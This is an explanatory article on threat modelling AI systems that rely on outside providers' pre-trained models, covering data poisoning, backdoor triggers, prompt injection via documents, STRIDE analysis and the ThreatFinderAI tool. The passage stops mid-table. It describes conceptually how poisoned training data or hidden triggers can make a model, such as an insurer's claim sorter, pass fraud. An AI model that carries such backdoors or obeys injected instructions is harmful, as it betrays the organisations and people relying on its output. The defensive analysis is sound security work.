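# The attack surface of AI systems built on pre-trained models from outside providers

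## What is an attack surface, and what changes when the model comes from outside?

Many organisations build their AI systems on a pre-trained model, which another organisation has already trained on a large body of data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes this as a common pattern for generative AI in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A small number of large models support a wide range of applications, and different organisations often collect the data, train the model and write the application. The provider is the organisation that trains the model or offers it as a service. The customer is the organisation that builds a system on the provider's model.

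The attack surface of a system is all the points at which an attacker could put something into it, take something out of it or change it. The *attack surface* entry in NIST's online glossary places those points on the system's boundary. For a web shop, they include the login page, the search box, the link to the payment company and the laptop of the employee who updates the prices. The list depends on where the boundary is drawn. If the boundary also includes the payment company's servers, the list gets longer, even if no code has changed.

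A threat model is a structured account of who might attack a system, what they could go after, how they would do it and what the owner does about it. One entry for the web shop might read: a thief with a stolen password orders goods on a customer's stored card, so the shop asks for a code by text message whenever the delivery address changes. Assets are the things that need protection, such as the stored card. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for software engineers, lists machine learning models and training data as assets alongside credit card data and medical images. The guide also tells designers to check the assumptions behind a design and consider what happens if they are false. Its examples include the assumptions that open-source components contain no malicious code and that cloud services are trustworthy. A company that uses a model from an outside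 provider makes a very similar assumption about that model.

Engineers usually draw a system before they look for threats. The standard drawing is the data-flow diagram, a notation from the 1970s with four elements. Security engineers later added a fifth, the trust boundary. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements*, except for a slightly fuller definition of the trust boundary.

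| Element | What it stands for | Example in a web shop |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | A person, organisation or program outside the designer's direct control | The shopper |
| Process | A task that receives data and changes it or sends it on | The program that adds up the bill |
| Data store | A place that holds data, briefly or permanently | The customer database |
| Data flow | Data moving between the other elements | The order on its way from the browser to the shop |
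| Trust boundary | A line where data or control passes between parties that do not fully trust each other | The line between the public internet and the shop's own network |

The external entity matters most here because outside providers are normally drawn as one. Adam Shostack, who wrote a textbook on threat modelling, defines it on the Shostack + Friends Blog as "a person or code outside your control". An older article, Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, puts external entities outside the scope of the system. These definitions differ, because a supplier can be outside the customer's control and still determine how the customer's product behaves. The notation shows such a supplier as an empty rectangle. That may be good enough for a payment company, since the shop can check each payment confirmation as it comes in. A model is much harder to check on arrival because of how models come to behave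 as they do.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If a shop gives free delivery on orders above €50, the number 50 is somewhere in its code or settings, where a colleague can read it. A machine-learning model also runs on code, but very little of its behaviour is written in that code.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, an early survey of machine-learning security, write most models as a function h(x; θ). Here x is the input and θ is a list of numbers, the model's parameters or weights. The code fixes the form of h and leaves θ open. Training fills it in. Given n examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ, a learning algorithm searches for the θ that makes the average error as small as possible:

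L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The term ℓ measures how far one prediction is from its answer. For a language model in pre-training, x is a stretch of text and y is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Every example is a term in that sum, so every example can affect θ and therefore what the model does. Replacing some of the examples can move the minimum even if the code stays exactly the same.

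A toy example with invented numbers shows the effect. A model flags every insurance claim above some amount T as suspicious, and training picks the T that gets the fewest past claims wrong. The past claims are genuine ones of €1,000, €2,000, €3,000 and €4,000, and fraudulent ones of €7,000, €8,000 and €9,000. A threshold of €5,000 makes no mistakes. Then somebody adds four false records labelled "genuine", two for €7,000 and two for €8,000. The €5,000 threshold now gets those four records wrong. A threshold of €8,000 gets only two wrong (it misses the real frauds of €7,000 and €8,000), and no other threshold does better. Training therefore moves T up to €8,000 or a little above, and frauds of €8,000 go through. Four records out of eleven is a huge share, and experiments on real models are needed to find out how small a share is enough.

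This is data poisoning, which means tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* distinguishes direct from indirect poisoning. In direct poisoning, the attacker alters the dataset itself, as when an insider who labels images deliberately mislabels some of them. In indirect poisoning, the attacker alters the sources before anyone collects them, for example by planting text on public web pages.

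A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In NIST's example, a square of white pixels makes an image model give the answer the attacker wants. For a model that reads insurance claims, the trigger could be an odd phrase in the description of the accident. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, or by changing the weights or the training code. To activate the backdoor, someone must then get the trigger into the model's input.

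A backdoor's trigger needs to be rare in normal use, which makes the backdoor hard to notice. Testers usually measure average accuracy over ordinary inputs. If the trigger appears in one ordinary input in a million, a model that fails every time it appears loses, on average, no more than one millionth of its measured accuracy. Papernot and colleagues make the general point that a test score estimates average error, so a model can be badly wrong on improbable inputs and still score well.

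### The stages of a model's life

Since the data shape the behaviour, it matters who handles them and when. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science on general-purpose AI, divides development into six stages, from data collection to updates after release. In practice the stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages.

The first stage is data collection, which covers gathering, buying, labelling and filtering the training data. For large language models, much of this data comes from the internet. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens for the most efficient training. People can't read that much, so developers write programs to remove duplicates, harmful content and private details. Google warns that tampering can happen at each cleaning step, and that a bug in an automatic labeller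 can do the same damage as an attacker. Filtering has improved, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), web-scale datasets still make it hard to curate and control what goes into pre-training.

Pre-training then uses the data to produce a base model, which has learned general patterns but does not yet work well as an assistant. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

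The provider next adjusts the base model in a stage called post-training. The datasets here are far smaller, and people make many of them by hand. They include example answers to sample questions, and comparisons in which a person marks the better of two answers. An attacker can poison this data too. Developers also increasingly use artificial data, and some train a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. A provider that uses someone else's model as the teacher has an outside supplier of its own, one step further from the customer.

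The provider then releases the model, either by running it on its own servers and selling access or by publishing the weights, which are the model's trained parameters. A model whose weights others can download and run is called an open-weight model.

Some models then go through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular use. For example, Google describes developers adapting a general image-recognition model to X-rays by training it on a set of medical scans. In the variant Google describes, developers freeze most of the weights and update only those used in the last few computations, so most of the weights in the finished model are still the provider's.

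The last stage is use. In the simplest case, the model's weights stay fixed and it responds to inputs such as a user's question, a document or a web page. Language models have a further weakness at this stage because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. An attacker can hide instructions in a document, and the model may carry them out.

Data from a system's use can also end up in its training. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, shows a typical AI system as a training environment and an operation environment, with data from daily operation flowing back into further fine-tuning. In such a system, a customer's input form is also an entry point to the training data.

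### Who runs which stage

The customer's share of this work depends on how the model is delivered. With a hosted service, the customer sends requests to a model on someone else's machines. A customer who downloads the weights runs the model and can fine-tune it first.

| Stage | Hosted service | Downloaded weights | Downloaded weights plus fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | Provider | Provider | Provider |
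| Pre-training | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Post-training | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Release | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Fine-tuning for the customer's use | Nobody | Nobody | Customer |
| Running the model | Provider | Customer | Customer |
| Building the product around it | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Some arrangements don't fit neatly into the table. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, so the customer picks the data and the training runs on the provider's machines. Other companies host open-weight models that they did not train. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), a paper with a checklist for researchers who use AI models, classifies this as hosted use because the customer doesn't run the model, even though its weights are open.

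The top four rows are the same in every column. A customer who downloads a model gets the result of the provider's work but usually can't see how the provider did it. Most open-weight models come without their training data or training code, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. One exception is Olmo 3, a family of models that the US research institute Ai2 (2025) released with the full training dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens. Ai2's customers can inspect the data, but they had no say in what went into it.

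Control over versions depends on who runs the model. A customer that runs its own copy can keep one exact version and be sure it hasn't changed. A customer of a hosted service relies on the host to keep that version available and unchanged, and the host may retire the model. But a host can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, while a downloaded copy keeps the flaw until its owner replaces it.

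Relying on outside models is largely the old problem of third-party software. Nearly every program contains libraries that its makers did not write, and NIST notes that AI, as software, inherits the weaknesses of the software supply chain. But AI development adds other dependencies, including data collection and third-party models, and the familiar remedies do not apply completely. Engineers who distrust an open-source library can read its source code, but a model file contains billions of numbers instead of readable code. According to NIST, scanning model files for known vulnerabilities helps with some supply-chain risks, but detecting a poisoned model requires new methods.

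### An invented example: the insurer

In a hypothetical case, an insurer downloads an open-weight language model and fine-tunes it on past claims and the decisions its staff made on them. It then uses the model to sort new claims into those it can pay at once, those that need a claims handler and those that look like fraud.

On a data-flow diagram, the provider and the policyholders are external entities. Fine-tuning and sorting are processes. The data stores hold the past claims, the downloaded model and the fine-tuned model. A trust boundary surrounds the insurer's network, and both the new claims and the model file cross it from outside.

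The insurer has long experience with incoming claims, and its software can reject a form that dates the accident next year. It is less familiar with the model file, which it can't check this way. The file is a consumed asset, meaning one made outside the customer's control and taken into its system. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), a paper by researchers at Intel, treats any control an attacker already has over such an asset as something the customer's system inherits.

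The archive is less safe than it looks because, although the insurer owns it, policyholders supplied much of its content. A fraudster whose inflated claims were approved three years ago has unintentionally contributed training examples that treat inflated claims as good ones. If the insurer fine-tunes again every year on its latest claims, a patient fraudster could add such examples deliberately.

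The provider appears in the diagram as a single empty rectangle at the edge. The insurer has never seen the web pages, labellers or filters the provider used, and the usual notation does not require the insurer to draw them. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) argue in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* that the insurer should draw the data collection anyway.

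## Why draw data collection that only the provider can see?

Von der Assen and colleagues recommend this in a single sentence of their paper introducing ThreatFinderAI, a threat-modelling tool. In the second of their method's seven steps, the designer draws the system and works through every stage of the model's life. They give data collection as an example of a stage to include "to capture the whole attack surface", even when the customer uses a pre-trained model and "even though a service provider may perform it transparently", meaning out of the customer's sight.

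In computing, a "transparent" process runs without the user noticing it, whereas in everyday English it is open to inspection. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) use the computing sense in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a guide for Microsoft's product teams. They hope that users of Microsoft's online services will inherit certain privacy defences "transparently", much as programmers get default protections whenever they compile their code. So the recommendation is to draw the data collection even though the customer can't see it.

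The rest of von der Assen and colleagues' method supplies a reason, though they don't argue the point further. ThreatFinderAI looks up known threats for the items on the diagram, such as data poisoning for training data from an untrusted source. If the diagram leaves out the training data, the tool can't look up the threats to it.

### How an omitted element drops out of the analysis

The same thing happens with STRIDE, a much older method from Microsoft that needs only pen and paper. Microsoft's engineers used to brainstorm threats over a diagram, and according to *STRIDE chart* (2007), they found that this worked a lot better with some structure. STRIDE stands for six types of threat, and the analyst asks which of the six could happen to each element of the data-flow diagram. Some combinations make no sense. For example, a data store has no special rights of its own, so an attacker can't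 gain extra rights through it.

| Threat | What the attacker does | External entity | Process | Data store | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone or something else | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tampering | Changes data or code | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repudiation | Does something and later denies it | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Information disclosure | Reads something secret | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
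| Denial of service | Makes something unavailable | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights they should not have | No | Yes | No | No |

The table follows the 2006 article *Threat Modeling* by Microsoft engineers, except for the word "sometimes". That marks a case Microsoft engineer Larry Osterman added in *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* Data stores often hold the logs that could disprove a denial, so an attacker may flood the logs first.

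Osterman also writes that any given diagram has a fixed set of threats. A team may not care about all of them, but every data flow on the diagram is at risk of tampering, disclosure and denial of service, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* points out. By the same logic, an element left off the diagram adds no threats to the set.

In the insurer's diagram, the provider is an external entity, drawn as a box with one outgoing arrow for the download of the model file. The box raises two questions. Could somebody pose as the provider and supply a fake model? Could the provider later deny having supplied this version? The arrow raises three more, about whether somebody could alter, read or block the file in transit.

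These five questions are reasonable, and the insurer can act on most of them. For instance, it can check for tampering during delivery by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the one the provider published. But a match only shows that the insurer received the file the provider released. The fingerprints would also match if somebody had poisoned the training data a year earlier, and none of the five questions covers that kind of tampering.

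Osterman leaves out tampering for external entities because they could be anything, including a human being, and it makes little sense to talk of tampering with a person. That reasoning works for a policyholder, but a provider has many data stores and processes, and an analyst who drew them would have to consider tampering for each one.

The 2006 article also contains an argument for drawing less. Its worked example is a fictional company, Fabrikam, that collects sales figures from its salespeople's laptops. The engineers first drew the programs and files on the laptops, then replaced them with plain external entities. They reasoned that an attacker on the other side of a trust boundary can do anything, so the server should trust nothing that arrives. On this view, drawing a provider as an external entity, an empty rectangle, means trusting nothing it sends.

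That works if the receiver can check what arrives. Fabrikam's server can reject a sales file that makes no sense, but the insurer has no comparable check for a model. The engineers also write that a complete threat model would cover the laptops' side. They criticise their own first diagram because it shows a database that nobody reads. They consider the reader in scope for security, even though a designer might not. One of their rules is that data must come from somewhere, so every data store needs a user who reads or writes it. This applies to training data because it has writers too.

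### The insurer's system, drawn twice

In the one-box drawing, the provider's model file enters the insurer's network, goes through fine-tuning and then sorts new claims.

The full drawing replaces the provider's rectangle with ten elements. People publish web pages. A collection program copies those pages, and data the provider licenses from other companies, into a store of collected data. A filtering program removes duplicates and unwanted material. Labelling contractors send labels to the filtering program, which writes the finished training data to another store. Training turns this data into a model, which the provider uploads to a model hub, a website where customers download model files. After the hub, the drawing is the same as before. Trust boundaries separate the provider's network from the public web, the data sellers, the contractors and the hub.

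Applying STRIDE to the provider's box and its arrow produced five questions, one of them about tampering. Applying it to the ten elements and the ten arrows between them and the insurer produces 66, including 17 about tampering (leaving out Osterman's extra case).

In the full drawing, the web pages are a data store and the people who publish them are an external entity. An analyst who drew the pages as an external entity too would not consider whether somebody could tamper with them, repeating the omission one step further from the customer.

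Many of the 66 questions will turn out to be unimportant. The insurer mainly needs to know which elements an attacker can write to, and whether anything written there can affect how the model sorts claims. This is a question about paths. Treat the drawing as a set of points joined by arrows, and let W(a) be the elements that attacker a can write to. If o is the output the customer relies on, the relevant entry points for that attacker are

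R(a) = { v in W(a) : a chain of arrows leads from v to o }

Both conditions matter. Anyone can write to the job application form on the insurer's website, but nothing entered there reaches the system that sorts claims. The provider's training program can affect that system's output, but a stranger can't normally write to the program.

An attacker might have a website but no policy with the insurer, no stolen passwords and no way to interfere with the download. In the one-box drawing, R(a) is empty, so this person appears harmless. In the full drawing of the same system, R(a) contains the public web pages.

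The full drawing adds these entry points:

| Element | Who could write to it |
|---|---|
| Public web pages | Anyone who can publish or edit a page that the provider collects |
| Licensed data | The seller, and the people or companies that supply the seller |
| Labels | The labelling contractors |
| Collected data and finished training data | The provider's staff, or an intruder in its network |
| Collection, filtering and training programs | The provider's staff, or an intruder in its network |
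| Model file on the hub | The hub's staff, or someone with the provider's password |

A path on the diagram only shows that influence is possible. The filter may remove the attacker's text, or the text may have no noticeable effect among trillions of other words. R(a) also excludes attackers who want to extract something from the system, since their paths run in the opposite direction.

Drawing a system can also show that an attack is harder than it seems. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), Adam Shostack discusses an attack from another Microsoft document, in which somebody adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model classifies a normal scan as abnormal. According to the document, this requires no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and found that the attacker would have to put the altered image back into the hospital's image store, which requires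 special access.

He also wouldn't expect analysts to discover such attacks with STRIDE without special training. The same is probably true of poisoning. If the training data is on the diagram, the analyst will ask about tampering, but will need some knowledge of machine learning to see that tampering could plant a backdoor.

### What practitioners have in mind

If nothing prompts analysts to ask about a threat, whether they find it depends on what they happen to remember that day, as Microsoft's 2006 article warns. An experienced analyst may still think of poisoned training data without a diagram. Two studies offer some evidence of what practitioners think of.

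For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked with machine learning at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Participants sketched their pipeline, the steps from data to finished product, and then marked where attacks could start. The researchers name three sketches as examples that explicitly include data capture, but they did not count the sketches that left it out, so the study doesn't show how common the omission is.

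One participant thought the only way to get a backdoor into the company's models was through malicious software modules. Another said that a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure. Both imagined a break-in, but poisoned examples can arrive as ordinary data. Five of the 15 participants didn't mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers raised them. Four placed responsibility for such threats elsewhere, for example with the client or other teams.

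*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. Almost half (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models, while 24.3% used none. When asked about their training data, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to it.

Grosse and colleagues point out that that last figure describes access to the final dataset. An attacker may still be able to tamper with the data at its public source. Among the respondents with inaccessible data, 47.1% used no public data, but about 17% took more than half of their data from public sources.

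The respondents were also describing their own projects, so someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a locked archive can truthfully answer "not accessible", regardless of what happened to the data used to train that model. Grosse and colleagues add that an attacker who plants a backdoor in a model that others later reuse doesn't need to alter the customer's data. The survey shows how common that situation was among people who build or adapt models. It doesn't cover customers who only use a hosted chatbot, because the researchers excluded people who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT.

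### What other guidance puts in scope

Published advice on threat modelling differs on whether the provider's data belongs in the analysis. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues told Microsoft's teams to assume that attackers had compromised both the training data and whoever supplied it. They included the stores of training data and the computers that host them in the analysis, and they wanted teams to ask who can contribute to each dataset. In one of their examples, a company copies figures on oil futures from a well-known website. An attacker who breaks into the website can poison the company's dataset without touching the company's own systems.

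Most of this advice concerns data that the team itself trains on. For outside models, Marshall and colleagues tell teams to list every third-party dependency, including data suppliers, and to ask themselves how they verify each one is trustworthy. They also ask whether the team uses pre-built models, but not what data those models learned from. Von der Assen and colleagues extend the same suspicion to data that somebody else trained on.

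In January 2024, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) published a risk analysis of large language models that lists 81 risks. Gary McGraw, one of its authors, places 23 of them (28%) in the "black box", the part that the provider controls and the customer can't see into. He confirmed the figure in an interview with Rik Farrow for the computing association USENIX.

This percentage depends on how finely the institute divided the risks, so it doesn't measure how much of the danger comes from the provider. In *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack complained that the institute's earlier list for machine learning in general mixed very different things and repeated some risks across components. The underlying diagram is more informative. As McGraw explains in Decipher's *Q&A*, the institute's general model of machine learning has nine components, and for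 large language models, four of them are inside the black box. The provider makes the decisions there, including which training data to use, and the customer inherits the risks of those decisions.

In a more recent post, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (February 2026), Microsoft instead wants designers to understand how the system assembles its prompts and memory, which outside data it takes in, which tools it can use and where a human has to approve its actions. The post mentions training data as one reason a model may fail unexpectedly, for example in some languages. It mentions data poisoning once, in a table comparing AI with traditional software. Microsoft does not ask what data the provider trained on or who could have altered it.

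The post does recommend mapping where untrusted data enters the system, and a reader could apply that to pre-training, but most of the surrounding advice is about data that arrives while the system is running. This may reflect priorities, since the post is largely about agents (AI systems that can take actions with tools), and instructions hidden in a document can make an agent do damage immediately. Still, a team that used the post as its only checklist could easily end up with the one-box drawing.

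### Is the larger drawing worth the trouble?

The insurer can't see or clean the provider's dataset, so drawing its collection may seem pointless. BIML partly accepts this objection. It includes a suggestion for regulators with each of the 23 black-box risks, and McGraw would like providers to disclose what went into a model, much as food companies list ingredients on a can. An individual customer can rarely demand such disclosure.

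But a customer can respond to a threat without removing its cause. The insurer could choose a provider that discloses more about its data, keep an older model to return to, or have a claims handler check every large claim. Companies already take similar precautions with other suppliers they can't control. The extra boxes are useful only if they change which precautions the insurer takes.

Some security engineers arrive at many of the same precautions without looking at the training data. Brauchler's (2024) *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, written for the security company NCC Group, treats the model itself as a possible attacker. Microsoft's 2026 post recommends designing the system on the assumption that the model may misunderstand what people want. Under either assumption, designers limit what the model can do and require human approval for risky actions. These precautions help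 whatever the cause of the bad behaviour, which is an advantage over tracing every possible cause.

Limiting the model's permissions helps less when the attacker only needs the model's normal output. The insurer can keep the model away from the payment system, but it bought the model to decide which claims look fine. If a backdoor makes the model mark a fraudulent claim "pay at once", the model is still within its permissions, and the answer looks like any other. These limits also don't help the insurer choose between two providers, one of which trains on pages that anyone can edit.

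Shostack instead questions whether any of this is new. Marshall and colleagues present their advice on training data as a change in how to view trust boundaries. In a 2020 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack is puzzled by that and asks why it isn't simply a matter of keeping track of all the boundaries. He does want the training data on the diagram, and suggests that the question "are you training from user-supplied inputs?" could become an instruction to draw a data-flow diagram that includes it. He seems to be right, because the full drawing of the insurer's system uses only the five standard elements. A team that already draws such diagrams has no new notation to learn.

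In the same post, Shostack notes that nobody had settled how to set the scope of such an analysis. This is the most serious practical problem with the full drawing. Every web page has an author, a computer it was written on and a hosting company. A teacher model from another company has its own training data. Without a rule for where to stop, the insurer's drawing would become unmanageably large.

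A starting point, from Microsoft's 2006 article, is to merge similar elements inside the same trust boundary. For outside models, a workable rule is to split an element only if different people can write to its parts or the customer would respond differently to an attack on each part.

Under this rule, the millions of public web pages stay a single element. Drawing the laptops people use to write them would add nothing, because anyone can already publish a page. A website that only a few people can edit, like the one with the oil prices, gets its own element if the provider relies on it heavily. A company whose model served as a teacher also gets its own element, because it is a new party that can influence the result.

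The provider's internal stores and programs can be drawn as one process, because the same staff and intruders could reach all of them and the insurer would respond in the same way. The web pages, data sellers, contractors and hub stay separate. This reduces the 66 questions to 36, nine of them about tampering.

The merged element has to be a process, because the table lists tampering for processes but not for external entities. A customer with time for only one change could therefore keep the provider as a single box and redraw it as a process. That would prompt the customer to consider tampering inside the provider, but the diagram still wouldn't show that strangers can write to some of the training data through the web.

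## How is a diagram turned into a list of threats?

Even the reduced version of the insurer's drawing raises 36 STRIDE questions, and answering them takes some knowledge of machine learning. ThreatFinderAI supplies part of that knowledge by looking up known threats. Von der Assen and colleagues divide the whole procedure into seven steps, several of which still depend on human judgement.

### The seven steps

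In the first step, the user sets the goal by naming the asset that matters most and the property it must keep. In one of the paper's examples, a company that wants a language model to pre-process complaints chooses data as the asset and confidentiality as the property. It could also have chosen integrity (nobody has tampered with the asset), availability, authorisation, or non-repudiation (nobody can later deny what they did).

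The second step is to draw the system. The tool includes a version of diagrams.net, a general-purpose diagram editor, with 72 extra symbols for the parts of an AI system. Von der Assen and colleagues made one symbol for each asset they found in a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Each symbol stores its category, such as data, model, procedure, actor or infrastructure, in a form a program can read. The tool relies on this information, so a plain rectangle labeled "training data" can't replace the symbol.

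**Step 3: extract the assets.** The tool reads the annotations and lists the assets, so this step needs no expertise.

**Step 4: look up the threats.** The tool searches three public catalogues of attacks, which come from ENISA, the software-security organisation OWASP and the US research organisation MITRE. Von der Assen and colleagues converted each catalogue into a graph that links every threat to the types of asset it affects and to a stage of the model's life. In simplified form, the result for a drawing D is a set of pairs:

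T(D) = { (a, t) : asset a is on D, and threat t can affect assets of a's type }

Adding an asset to the diagram can lengthen this list but never shortens it. How much the provider's training data adds depends on what else the diagram shows. The insurer fine-tunes on its archive of past claims, so data poisoning appears on its list even if the diagram shows the provider as an empty rectangle. Including the provider's data adds the same threat in a second place, with different attackers and precautions. A company that only sends questions to a hosted model has no training data of its own, so the provider's may be the only training data it could include.

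In **step 5**, the user decides which threats go into the threat model. The tool highlights threats to the asset and property from step 1, and the user can filter the rest by asset, impact or life-cycle stage.

In step 6, the tool searches the same catalogues for controls (measures against a threat) that fit the stage at which the threat arises. For example, monitoring how people use a model is a control for the stage when the model is in operation.

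**Step 7 quantifies the remaining risk.** A software team could stop after step 6, but a company that wants to compare this risk with its other risks goes on to estimate, for each kind of harm, the lowest and highest likely loss, the lowest and highest number of occurrences, and how confident it is in those ranges. The tool fits a Poisson distribution to the number of events and a log-normal distribution to the size of the loss. The log-normal has a long tail, which allows for a few very large losses. The tool draws from both distributions 100,000 times and reports the loss at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles as the optimistic, expected and pessimistic cases.

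### What the catalogues contain on providers and their data

The tool's description of a model's life cycle comes from ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020). An early stage is data ingestion, in which data arrives from several sources. ENISA's list of the people and companies involved includes model providers, who supply pre-trained models, and data brokers, who sell training data. The life cycle therefore includes both an outside provider and the provider's own suppliers.

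OWASP's *AI Security Overview* describes the second catalogue, the AI Exchange, as a continually updated guide of more than 300 pages with over 170 authors. Its chapter on threats that arise before a model goes into use covers the insurer's problem almost exactly. OWASP's *Development-time threats* lists several ways to poison data, including changing the data at a supplier that trains a model on it and then delivers the model. A separate entry covers models that an attacker has manipulated before delivery, either through the data or by changing the parameters directly.

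OWASP also sorts the controls by who can apply them. Only the provider can protect the database of training examples. The customer can check where the model came from, limit the harm that bad output could do, and try to weaken a backdoor with further training on clean data. An insurer that looks up this threat can therefore apply some of the controls itself but can only ask the provider about the others.

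Responsibility also varies within a single product. In OWASP's example, a request passes through a hosted general-purpose model, a classifier on the company's own servers and a third model that the company fine-tuned. OWASP recommends recording who is responsible for each component instead of giving the whole product one label. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025), part of a shorter list of risks for language-model applications, also counts third-party models and data as supply-chain risks.

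The third catalogue, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), groups attack techniques under 16 attacker aims, which it calls tactics, such as gaining access or stealing data. Its entry on training data poisoning covers adding, removing and changing examples, altering labels, and interfering with data collection. MITRE adds that the effect may persist after the poisoned data is no longer accessible. *ATLAS* has separate entries under supply-chain compromise for data, including the work of outside labelling services, and for models that companies download and fine-tune.

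An analyst using ATLAS has to combine several entries to trace a path from a poisoned web page to the insurer. The supply-chain entry on data covers datasets that victims use in their own projects, and the one on models mainly covers tampered files. OWASP's guide describes the whole path in one line, so it is useful to search more than one catalogue even though their contents overlap heavily.

All three catalogues have changed or aged since ThreatFinderAI appeared in 2024. On 31 July 2026, for instance, MITRE added an entry on tampering with prompt templates, which assemble a model's prompt and can come in the same file as its weights. The tool stores each catalogue as a file, and a file from 2024 can't contain that entry. Keeping these files current may become easier, because MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026) announces an official ATLAS knowledge graph.

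Even a current catalogue of threats is incomplete. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, used a language-model system to extract 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 55 from research papers and 12 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. ATLAS lacked several of these threats, including ways to steal models through commercial interfaces. They name data collection, training, testing and use as the four most targeted phases.

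The insurer can't tell from a catalogue entry how often an attack happens. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, calls the ATLAS, OWASP and ENISA lists static catalogues that don't connect attacks to financial losses. Huwyler proposes nine categories and applies them to 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025. Misuse accounts for 81 incidents, unreliable output for 36 and the supply chain for seven. The other six categories, which include poisoning, account for the remaining nine.

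These figures suggest that the insurer should worry about misuse and plain errors before poisoned training data. But the figures come from public reports, which leave out backdoors that companies never notice.

### The healthcare trial

Von der Assen and colleagues first tested ThreatFinderAI on a platform that was being developed for collecting and sharing clinical data and training models on it. Four experts drew the system and looked for threats without the tool. Two of them specialised in conventional cybersecurity, one in AI security and one in data science. They searched industry reports and research papers by hand and found 44 threats.

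ThreatFinderAI's graph held 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts identified. The other 52 are entries in the graph, not necessarily real threats that the experts missed. The overlap is also less impressive than it looks, because the experts drew on the same kind of literature that the catalogues summarise.

Seven people who reported no cybersecurity knowledge then watched a video tutorial, received a description of the platform and built their own threat models with the tool. The original experts reviewed the results and judged that four of the seven had identified all the relevant threats. Participants also rated the tool on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored out of 100.

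| Participant's degree | Usability score | Found all relevant threats |
|---|---|---|
| Master's in data science | 55 | Yes |
| Master's in data science | 70 | Yes |
| Bachelor's in software systems | 85 | Yes |
| Bachelor's in software systems | 52.5 | No |
| Bachelor's in information systems | 52.5 | No |
| Master's in pharmacy | 75 | Yes |
| Master's in law | 45 | No |

The mean score is 62.1, which von der Assen and colleagues describe as acceptable. The four people who found everything also gave the four highest scores. They may have built better threat models because they found the tool easier to use, or they may have rated it more kindly because they felt they had done well, but seven participants are too few to tell.

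The most surprising success was that of the pharmacist, who understood little about AI and had trouble identifying the assets. This result suggests that a catalogue can replace some expertise. Three participants missed some threats, so the paper's summary that participants identified all potential threats is overstated.

The measure of success was also lenient. A participant who accepted all 96 threats without reading them would have a list containing everything the experts had found, even though more than half of its entries would not be on the experts' list. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to discard less relevant threats, but they don't report how many irrelevant ones the participants kept. A list twice as long as necessary would take a real team extra time to work through.

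The trial shows that some beginners can produce a complete list with ThreatFinderAI. Because it had no comparison group of similar people working without the tool, it does not show how much better they did than they would have with a printed catalogue and the same tutorial.

### The law firm's letters

The second test was a case study at a Swiss legal advisory company. Its advisers often write letters of objection, which assistants put together from a template and the client's details. The company wanted to know what could go wrong if a hosted language model drafted the letters.

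The company chose customer data as the key asset and confidentiality as the goal. Integrity and availability mattered less, because an adviser would read each letter and assistants could write letters by hand if the system failed. A cloud specialist then drew a diagram of the planned system, which included the existing customer database on one cloud platform, the language model on another, and an outside service that supplied case files.

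The tool extracted ten assets from the drawing. Because the goal was confidentiality, it displayed only four of them: customer information, case files, the prompt and the model's output. For customer information, it suggested six threats from OWASP's catalogue. The specialist removed the threats that arise during model development, on the grounds that nobody would train a model on the customer data. Three threats remained:

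- The prompt could leak sensitive data.
- The output could contain sensitive data, such as client details or copyrighted text.
- Someone could steal data from the customer database.

The company already faced the third threat, so the study focused on the other two. The tool's suggested controls included removing personal details, filtering sensitive fields and having a person review the output. The company considered all of them feasible. The revised plan was to anonymise each prompt automatically, record what went in and out, and check each letter before use.

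Anonymisation could still fail, which might lead to a fine or drive customers away, and a letter could still reproduce copyrighted text from the case files and cause a legal dispute. The table gives the study's estimates for a ten-year period and the simulated losses, in Swiss francs.

| Scenario | Estimated events | Estimated loss per event | Optimistic | Expected | Pessimistic |
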